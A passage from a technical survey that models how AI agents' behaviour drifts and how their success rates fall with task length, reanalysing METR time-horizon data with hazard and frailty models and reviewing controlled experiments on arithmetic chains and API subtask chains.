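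If crossing the limit counts as a failure, this process has a survival curve like those of the Markov chains. After a short initial period, the hazard is nearly constant at about 0.12% per turn, and the half-life is about 570 turns. Average drift can therefore stay stable while survival falls exponentially.

The outcome is also very sensitive to the strength of the pull. In the table below, α and σ stay the same and the limit is 0.4.

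| Recovery rate γ | Long-run mean | Standard deviation | Above 0.4 at a given moment | Reaches 0.4 within 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 2.3% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.14% | 70% |
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.061 | 0.007% | 11% |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 0.0003% | 0.8% |

This sensitivity helps someone designing a contract, because a modestly stronger pull prevents most crossings, but it also makes crossings very hard to predict. If γ is estimated at 0.1 and the estimate could be wrong by 20% in either direction, crossings could occur in anywhere from one run in nine to almost every run. The design rule gives γ = 0.101 for 99% confidence, yet that value still leaves about a 65% chance of crossing during the run.

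### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that the pull is proportional to drift, but the contract's correction in Bhardwaj's live tests was not. When the agent broke a soft rule, which permits recovery, the monitor prompted it again, at most once per turn. An agent whose behaviour had shifted without breaking a rule got no correction, and one that had broken several soft rules got only one retry. If that correction supplied most of the pull, large excursions would last longer than the linear model predicts.

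Another way to test the linear model is to regress each turn's change in drift on the current level of drift. For an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process scored once per turn, the slope is exp(−γ) − 1, which is always between −1 and 0. Five of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues fitted were below −1. Taken literally, they describe drift that overshoots its equilibrium from one turn to the next, which no Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process does. Scores that vary independently around a fixed level would have a slope of −1.

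The assumption of Gaussian noise is doubtful because the drift score jumps when the agent breaks a rule. Bhardwaj's tests scored 12 rules per turn. If the rules have equal weight and together make up 60% of the drift score (the default in the second Contracts paper), each broken rule adds 0.05. That is more than 1.5 times the example's σ, and a single misunderstanding could lead the agent to break several rules at once. Such jumps would make crossings more frequent than in the Gaussian calculation.

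A Gaussian process can also fall below zero, but the score is a distance and cannot be negative. Bhardwaj argues that the probability of reaching zero is negligible for a well-designed contract. In the example, zero is as far below the mean as 0.4 is above it, so the model gives a 0.14% chance of a negative score at a given moment, but about a 70% chance of one at some point in 1,000 turns. Like the design rule, Bhardwaj's argument relies on the probability at a single moment rather than over a whole run.

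The model also assumes that its parameters stay constant, which is a strong assumption for long runs. The natural drift rate might rise as an agent's context fills up, or the pull might weaken as the original instructions become a smaller part of the context. If α slowly doubled from 0.02 to 0.04 in the example, mean drift would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Such a rise could not be predicted from a plateau over the first hundred turns.

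The omission of irreversible states seems the most serious for safety. Bhardwaj's contracts do have them, since a single violation of a hard rule, such as one against revealing personal data, breaches the contract. The monitor in the live tests logged these violations but did not attempt recovery. In the drift score, however, a hard violation may add only 0.05 and disappear from later turns, so a run could leak a customer's records and still have low average drift.

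Adding an absorbing state would correct this. Suppose the chance of an irreversible breach at each turn is 0.01 times the current drift. With mean drift at 0.2, the long-run hazard is about 0.002 per turn, and only 14% of runs survive 1,000 turns. A stronger pull still lowers the hazard, which is proportional to α/γ, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit as the run continues, even though mean drift stays finite.

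### Memory that drifts without a pull

Some agents keep a lasting memory that they rewrite as they work. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can remove the restoring force. In its example, a user says they like mildly spicy food. The agent summarises this as "likes spicy food", a later summary becomes "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. Each summary replaces the one before it, so nothing pulls the memory back to what the user said.

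Lam and colleagues propose a conceptual framework and hypothesize that drift grows roughly linearly, which they leave for others to test, for instance on runs of more than 100 turns. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, credits them with a diffusion model of drift and a figure of about 1,000 interactions. Their paper contains no diffusion equation and no simulation of that length, so the figure should not be treated as a simulation result.

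Lam and colleagues do provide a bound. If each update adds at most ε to the memory's distance from the truth, the distance after T updates is at most Tε. This is the worst case, in which every error points the same way. Independent errors with no preferred direction would partly cancel, and the distance would typically grow with √T, as in a random walk. With ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the worst case is 10, while a random walk with steps of that size has a standard deviation of 0.32. Lam and colleagues measure distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), which cannot exceed 2. With ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 2 after 200 updates, so it is uninformative from then on.

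The bound also depends on ε limiting how much an update can increase the memory's distance from the truth. Limiting the difference between consecutive versions of the memory, which is easier to measure, would not be enough, because the cosine distance from the original can exceed the sum of the distances between versions. For example, two rewrites that each differ by 0.01 from the version before can leave the memory 0.04 from the original.

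To limit drift, Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unchangeable log of the original observations and reconciling the memory with it every N updates. Errors can then build up for at most N updates, so the bound becomes Nε plus any error left by the reconciliation. But the method has to distinguish drift from legitimate change. If a user moves house, pulling the memory back to the old address would introduce an error. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model has the same problem because it treats every departure from its reference as drift.

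Periodic resets also limit average drift better than they limit its peaks. Suppose drift has the same α = 0.02 and σ = 0.03 as before, but nothing pulls it back between resets, and each reset returns it to zero. Resetting every 10 turns keeps average drift at 0.1, half the level in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck example. But because drift builds up unopposed between resets, the chance that it reaches 0.4 within 1,000 turns is about 91%, compared with 70% in that example. Resetting every 5 turns reduces the chance to about 0.1%.

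## What success rates on tasks of different length show

The models described so far differ in how quickly success should fall as tasks get longer. With a constant hazard, success falls exponentially. If uncorrected errors build up, as in the three-state chain, the hazard rises during a task. The hazard could also fall, for instance if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. Analysts have used METR's public data to argue for all three patterns, even though the data seem well suited to deciding between them. The dataset contains tens of thousands of runs on tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

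The hazard in the third hour of a task is hard to estimate from METR's data, because they show only whether each run completed its task, and each task has only one length. Analysts have to compare three-hour tasks with different tasks that take two hours.

### A half-life for each agent

Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposed the constant-hazard model of software tasks, using success rates published by Kwa and colleagues. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon T is also its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

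The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

Ord drew exponential curves over the results for six agents. These curves fitted better than METR's log-logistic curves for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential as a starting assumption because it has one parameter instead of two, but called for a formal comparison. The exponential fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

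### Weibull fits

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes with t. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by 24% every time t doubles.

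Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The estimate for people was about 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but κ did not correlate with model size. The table gives the success rates these values of κ imply for agents with the same 50% horizon T.

| Shape κ | Tasks of length T/10 | T | 2T | 8T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
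| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 41% | 22% |

With a lower shape parameter, the success rate is higher on long tasks and lower on short ones. The 22% in the last row is consistent with the human results, since 12 hours is eight times 1.5 hours.

Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not treat the new curve's better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

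Hamilton suggested that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI models keep a higher background failure rate throughout. If so, developers should train models to reduce their hazard as they work. An agent with a falling hazard would also need less checking late in a task than at the start.

Hamilton was cautious about these conclusions. The Weibull curve fitted better than the log-logistic for seven models and worse for seven others. Hamilton also acknowledged that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in METR's data.

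### Easy and hard tasks

Differences in difficulty can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, so its hazard is constant within every task. An analyst who cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones sees only the average success rate at each length.

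| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 37% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 43% | almost 0 | 22% | 10% |

The apparent hazard falls from 50% to 10% because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks by two hours. After that, the average success rate falls only as fast as success on the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the averages at one and eight hours has a shape parameter of 0.38, about the same as Hamilton's estimate for people.

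The apparent hazard can fall even when the hazard rises within every task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with hazards of 5%, 10% and 15% over three successive hours, and half are hard, with hazards of 80%, 90% and 95%. The apparent hazard is then 42.5%, 24% and 17%.

Demographers described this effect in the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He noted that some tasks are probably easier than others per unit of time, so averaging their exponential curves would make the hazard appear to decline even if it were constant within every task.

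METR's tasks do seem to differ in this way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI model repeated the same task, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would be about 60%.

Errors in the human times add to the apparent differences in difficulty. A research note from METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task that takes 20 minutes but is rated at one hour will look like an unusually easy one-hour task.

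The comparison between people and AI models is even less reliable. Each AI model has its own curve, but the human curve combines results from people of different ability, as Ord also pointed out in 2025. Combining them would lower κ for people even if no individual's hazard fell during a task. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that people are better at correcting their mistakes.

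### What a fitted shape can rule out

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what a fitted curve implies about the hazard within tasks. Zhao used a frailty model, writing Z for each task's difficulty factor. The hazard changes in the same way within every task, with shape k. (This k has nothing to do with the number of runs in pass^k.) The chance of completing a task of length t and difficulty Z is

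exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

The observed success curve S(t) is the average of this over all values of Z. Its shape is κ, while k is the shape within a task.

Zhao shows that a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k equal to or greater than κ, but from no smaller k, so κ gives only a lower bound on k. The bound holds because each task has a constant hazard, Z, when length is measured by u = (t/s)^k instead of t. On this scale, mixing tasks can make the apparent hazard fall or stay level but never rise. A Weibull curve with shape κ in t has shape κ/k in u, and its hazard would rise if κ/k were above 1, so κ cannot be larger than k.

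A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), a constant one (k = 1) or a rising one (k = 2). Each can produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable distribution of difficulty, so more tasks of the same kind would not distinguish them. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard within every task, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 from which Ord concluded that hazards decline.

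The same bound applies to METR's log-logistic curve, with β in place of κ. If β is above 1, the frailty model allows only a rising hazard. If β equals 1, the hazard can also be constant, and if β is below 1, it can be rising, constant or falling. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

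### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information, because a task is equally difficult each time it is run. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If every task were equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both succeed (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41%, of the time.

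The agent's success rate on two-hour tasks is also 41%. The two figures match because, with a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than a fresh start, so two one-hour runs would carry the same total risk as a single run of less than two hours. If the hazard fell, they would carry the same risk as a single run of more than two hours.

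The general rule takes one line of algebra. For a task of difficulty Z, two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Since 2(t/s)^k equals (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k, averaging over Z gives

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

On a chart with a logarithmic time axis, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings. A constant hazard gives a shift of one doubling. A smaller shift indicates a rising hazard, and a larger shift indicates a falling one.

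If an agent has a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, two runs of the same task at its 50% horizon T both succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. If the observed rate is 40%, k can be calculated from the single-run curve, which reaches 40% at a length of 1.66T. Solving 2^(1/k) = 1.66 gives 1/k = 0.73 and k = 1.4, which means the hazard is rising.

METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of k. If the model always succeeded on a third of the tasks near its horizon and had an even chance on each task in the third with mixed results, two runs would both succeed on 1/3 + 1/12, or 42%, of all these tasks. With Zhao's estimate of β = 1.11 for the model, this gives a k of about 2.3.

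### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to both of METR's public data releases. The older one has 170 tasks. The newer one, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

For each task, Zhao estimated the chance that two runs would both succeed as the share of pairs of runs in which both did. A task with four successes in six runs has six successful pairs out of 15, or 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, but that method overestimates the chance on average when there are few runs. Zhao then estimated 1/k for each AI model and tested how the result changed with the choice of tasks, weights and runs.

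In more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. Many of these intervals were calculated from overlapping data, and Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard rather than evidence against one.

Zhao defined leading models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Many of the intervals for these models contained only values that correspond to a rising hazard. The table gives the number of such intervals for each of three choices of data.

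| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human times from timed attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

In the older release, the estimates of k for the five leading models ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. For two of them, o3 and GPT-5, β was above 1, so the single-run curves alone indicated a rising hazard in the frailty model. In the newer release, β was above 1 for only one of the ten leading models, so the evidence for a rising hazard depends more on the repeated runs.

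The last row of the table is the main reason for doubt about the newer release. Removing the tasks with estimated times leaves most of the suite but drops many of the longest tasks, which probably widens the intervals. But the estimates of 1/k also changed. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks only and 0.98 with estimated times only. The third figure covers fewer models, but it is still odd that the combined data give a lower figure than either part. Some of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of tasks. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, without evidence to confirm either.

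METR's latest results, from Kinniment and colleagues, are too recent to be in Zhao's analysis. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they include new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. These tasks should show more of the success curve. But their lengths are estimates, and tasks with estimated lengths gave the least evidence of a rising hazard in Zhao's analysis.

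### Conditions on the result

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If an outage made several runs fail together, their outcomes would agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the estimate of k would be too high. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, which started at least an hour apart. A direct test found almost no extra correlation within batches, but the test was weak. In simulations, it detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Bringing the estimates back to a constant hazard would require a considerably larger correlation, between 0.26 and 0.65 for the leading models in the newer release.

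Dropping tasks that every model solves or that none does can also affect the result, because those tasks help to show how much difficulty varies. In Zhao's simulations, dropping them raised the estimate of 1/k by between 0.15 and 0.32, which could make a rising hazard look constant.

Random errors in the human times have a similar effect, flattening the success curve and usually making 1/k too large. Zhao's exploratory correction for these errors lowered the median 1/k for leading models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release, which strengthens the case for a rising hazard. The correction could be too large, though, depending on how the errors arose.

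The frailty model also assumes that the distribution of difficulty is the same at every task length. This is doubtful, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Zhao's results for leading models were nearly unchanged without tasks shorter than 8 minutes, but this still leaves the tasks of 8 to 30 minutes in that range.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it used METR's repeated runs to estimate the distribution of difficulty without assuming its form, and found corrected Weibull shapes above 1. Zhao also cites work by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría on the same runs, which found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single success. With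 a constant hazard it would be four times shorter, so the result implies a k of about 1.6. The agreement makes a mistake in any one analysis less likely, but all three use METR's data and could share a bias in the tasks.

### The prefix assumption

The most important condition is the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as the same work in a one-hour task. Suppose instead that longer tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because they involve more code, and that the agent's hazard is constant within each task, at 0.1 per hour for one-hour tasks, 0.2 for two-hour tasks and 0.4 for four-hour tasks. The total hazards are then 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6. A single process whose hazard rises steadily (k = 2) would give the same totals. Repeated runs would not distinguish these two explanations, because every run of a task has the same length.

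In this example, the estimated k of 2 is the sum of a within-task shape of 1 and a length effect of 1. The hazard at any given step grows in proportion to task length raised to the power of the length effect. The anonymous paper shows that when both effects follow power laws, only this sum can be estimated from METR's data. An estimate of 2.5 might therefore combine a shape of 0.5, which means the hazard falls within tasks, with a length effect of 2.

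Zhao proves a more general version. If each task's chance of success would fall with length, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption will always fit the final outcomes exactly, whether or not the assumption is true. So no method that uses only those outcomes can tell whether it is true. In controlled experiments, described in the next section, Zhao found that the assumption can fail.

The lower bound from a fitted curve also depends on the prefix assumption. Without that assumption, even a κ above 1 wouldn't rule out a falling hazard within tasks. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence for a falling hazard but doesn't establish a rising one. It is safer to interpret a k above 1 as meaning that, for tasks with the same difficulty factor, the total risk of failure grows faster than in proportion to the human time.

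### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters most when someone uses a 50% horizon to predict where an agent would be highly reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 makes a convenient example. In the newer release, Zhao estimated its 50% horizon T at 294 minutes and its β at 0.80. Its 99% horizon under three curves is

- T × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 for a constant hazard,
- T × (1/99)^(1/β) for the log-logistic curve,
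- T × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/κ) for the Weibull curve.

For a fair comparison, the Weibull curve should be as steep as the log-logistic curve at T. This requires κ = β/(2 ln 2), or 0.58 here. The constant-hazard curve has no second parameter to adjust.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on tasks of length 10T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 95 min | 45 min | 4.3 min | 25 s | 0.1% |
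| Log-logistic | 52 min | 19 min | 57 s | 3 s | 14% |
| Weibull | 41 min | 11 min | 12 s | 0.2 s | 7% |

The estimates of the 80% horizon differ by a factor of 2.3, and those of the 99% horizon by a factor of 22. In this example, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about one fifth as long as the log-logistic curve. Ord reports a ratio of one twentieth with Hamilton's separately fitted curves. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

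In a research note, METR tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and the usual log-logistic curve did about equally well, so METR's data do not show which of the two is better. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

More short tasks would help distinguish the two curves. On one-minute tasks, the log-logistic curve in the example predicts 99.0% success and the Weibull curve 97.4%. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 400 independent tasks of that length, while METR's newer release has 228 tasks of all lengths. Repeating the same few tasks many times would not be enough, because the curves describe an average over tasks.

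Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the extrapolation harder still. The METR note includes a version of the log-logistic curve in which success can never exceed 99.5%, so no task is short enough for 99.9% reliability. With the same T and β as before, the 99% horizon in the example would fall from 57 to 24 seconds. Failures on short tasks can also affect the 50% horizon, because they make the whole fitted curve less steep. When METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better.

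The curves also imply different delays before agents become reliable. An agent with a 99% horizon of one hour would have a 50% horizon of 69 hours under a constant hazard, about 310 hours under the log-logistic curve and about 1,500 hours under the Weibull curve. If horizons double every four months and the shapes of the curves stay the same, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 24, 33 or 42 months after the 50% horizon does, respectively.

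All of these figures are for a task chosen at random from METR's suite. Someone who knows more about a task can often make a better estimate. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the 99% horizon is about 30 seconds for a random task but nearly 6 minutes for a task known to be easy. Knowing that the agent has already completed a task also improves the estimate. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks on its first run. On a second run, it completes 82% of the tasks it completed the first time, because nine in ten of them are easy.

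## Experiments that change task length or insert errors

Testing the prefix assumption requires the same task at two lengths and a record of where each run first went wrong. METR's data have neither, so Zhao built a task with both and ran four experiments on it. Zhao fixed each experiment's design and main tests before collecting its data.

### The same steps in a longer task

The task is a chain of arithmetic. The model receives a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and has to report every value of

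x(k) = a(k) × x(k−1) + b(k).

All the values lie between 0 and 9. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version, with the same starting number and coefficients. A step here is one calculation within a single answer, not an agent's cycle of acting and observing.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 of these chains eight times at each length with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. Under the prefix assumption, the two rates would differ only by chance. The model did better with the shorter version on 65 chains, worse on 17 and equally well on 18.

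The later experiments used new chains and found the same effect. In every row of the table, the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Success lost on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, developer's recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
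| Test of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

With the recommended settings, nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loss came just before step 24, where the short task ends. Of the runs that had been correct so far, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

The hazard also rose within the longer task. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the pilot's 48-step runs were right throughout, whereas p^N predicts 76%, the square of the 24-step success rate. Most of the shortfall arose in the second half, since fewer than a third of the runs that were still right at step 24 were right at step 48.

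The later steps were not inherently harder than the earlier ones. In the experiment on causes, Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value. Its failure rate for each block of six steps was then between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as when it did the first half of the chain as a short task.

### Longer lists or more requested steps

A 48-step task has longer lists than a 24-step task and also asks for more values. To separate these differences, Zhao gave the model the 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 values. This required an extra sentence of instructions, so Zhao also tested the 24-entry lists with the same sentence added. The total loss is then exactly the sum of the losses from the extra sentence, the longer lists and the additional values.

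| Change to the task | Loss for Qwen3-8B | Loss for gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for twice as many values (and dropping the sentence) | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists were the largest part for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than the lengths at which researchers usually study long-context problems. But the model also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, so the cause could be the search for the right entry in a longer list or the longer reasoning.

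The effect of asking for more values is less certain. For Qwen3-8B, it was indistinguishable from zero in this experiment and 3.7 points in an earlier one. For gpt-oss-20b, part of the effect came from runs that gave no readable answer (69 of 800 at length 96). Excluding these runs reduces the loss from 11.4 to 8.2 points, still clearly above zero.

These results matter for interpreting the estimates of k from METR's data, because extra difficulty at the start of longer tasks looks like a hazard that rises during a task. Zhao applied the repeated-runs method to the pilot's final outcomes alone and estimated k at about 7.4. The same method applied to checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave about 3.8. The hazard did rise within runs, but the final outcomes made the rise look much steeper.

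It is unclear how far this result applies to agents. The task is synthetic, and the model has no tools and gets no feedback that could reveal a mistake. A software task that takes a person four hours may not start with more material to read than a one-hour task. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Even on the short task, Qwen3-8B's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% with one set of chains and 5.4% with another.

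### Twenty API subtasks in a row

An experiment with agents, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite error in p^N. It tested 19 models on simulated web services, which the agents operated through programming interfaces (APIs). Each simulated world has a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a request fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to refresh the token and fetch a sensor reading. The agents attempted the subtasks individually and in chains of increasing length, with five runs of each.

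GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If subtasks succeeded or failed independently, it would complete 0.949^20, or about 35%, of the 20-subtask chains. It completed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap across all 19 models, with a predicted rate of 41.4% and an observed rate of 74.4%. This comparison used each model's own pass rates in each world and left out two worlds whose 20-subtask chains no model completed.

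They give two explanations, one of which is selective grading. The instructions for a chain state a single final goal, and the grader checks only the final answer, the final state of the system and any earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can skip much of the storyline. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If only about six subtasks were required, GPT-5.5's solo pass rate would predict its observed success rate even if subtasks were independent.

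The other explanation is correlated competence, meaning a model that handles the early subtasks in a world also tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in some runs. Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much each explanation contributes. Grading all 20 subtasks in every chain would help separate the two.

Of the 219 failed runs in the nine remaining worlds, 169 came from two. In the other seven, the models completed about 92.5% of the 20-subtask chains, almost the same as their 92.9% pass rate on single subtasks. In the two difficult worlds, nearly every failed run left the simulated system in the correct state but gave a final answer that the grader rejected, for instance because a field was missing. This pattern is closer to a difficulty factor shared by all runs of a task than to a small risk that builds up with each subtask.

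### Do correlated errors make success fall faster?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positive correlation makes success fall faster than p^N. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the covariance between errors at any two steps, their upper limit on the chance of completing N steps without an error is

exp(−εN − cN(N − 1)/2).

A larger covariance lowers this limit. Two steps are enough to show that the limit is wrong. Let A equal 1 if the first step is right and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for the second. The chance that both are right is the average of A × B, and by the definition of covariance

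P(both right) = p² + Cov(A, B).

The covariance between successes equals the covariance between errors, so positive correlation raises the chance that both steps succeed. If two steps each have a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, both steps are right 81% of the time. If the errors always occur together, both steps are right 90% of the time. The covariance is then 0.09, and the formula gives an upper limit of 75%, which is below the actual 90%.

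Khanal and colleagues correctly derive that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors, but they wrongly infer that fewer runs will be error-free. If the average number of errors stays the same and the errors cluster in fewer runs, more runs usually have none.

With three or more steps, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee this. Suppose three steps each have a 10% chance of an error, all three go wrong together 1.1% of the time, and exactly two never go wrong together. Every pair is positively correlated, yet the chance of no errors is 72.2%, slightly below the 72.9% for independent steps. The guarantee does hold if an agent with no errors so far is at least as likely as average to get the next step right, because every factor in the survival product is then at least p, so the product is at least p^N. Khanal and colleagues suggest that a confused agent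 tends to stay confused, which would satisfy this condition, because having made no errors is evidence that the agent is not confused.

The mistake affects their advice on training, which is to prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. If a task requires an error-free run and the average error rate stays the same, less correlation would usually mean fewer successes. The advice could still make sense for tasks that can tolerate a few isolated errors but not a cluster of them.

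### What *Beyond pass@1* measured

Khanal and colleagues tested 10 open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in all. With a standard agent loop, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

They compare these rates with p^N by treating medium tasks as two short tasks and long tasks as four. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium tasks, but it completed only 12.1%. Qwen3 30B completed 22% of the long tasks, below the predicted 33%. The same calculation for all ten models shows that six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one of them by a negligible margin, but eight did better than predicted on long tasks.

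The exponents are also doubtful. They roughly match the number of steps in the software examples, where typical successful runs took 4 to 6 steps on a short task and 15 to 25 on a long one. But some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls. Partial-credit scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of length with differences between tasks.

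One result does resemble Zhao's. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start. Their first subtasks may also have been larger.

Khanal and colleagues also gave the agents a notepad, whose contents the software added to the prompt at every turn. In the two groups with the longest tasks, the notepad lowered six models' partial-credit scores and raised none.

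Their finding that stronger models have more "meltdowns" should be treated with more caution. They detect meltdowns by the variety of tools used in a window of five calls, and count one only if the agent uses at least four different tools. An agent that repeated one action 81 times, as in the Alex Turner run, would score zero. The 19% meltdown rate for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks may therefore show only that it used a wider range of tools.

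### Inserting errors into the history

Comparing runs with and without early errors can't show whether an error causes later ones, because hard tasks produce more early errors and more later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by inserting errors deliberately. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

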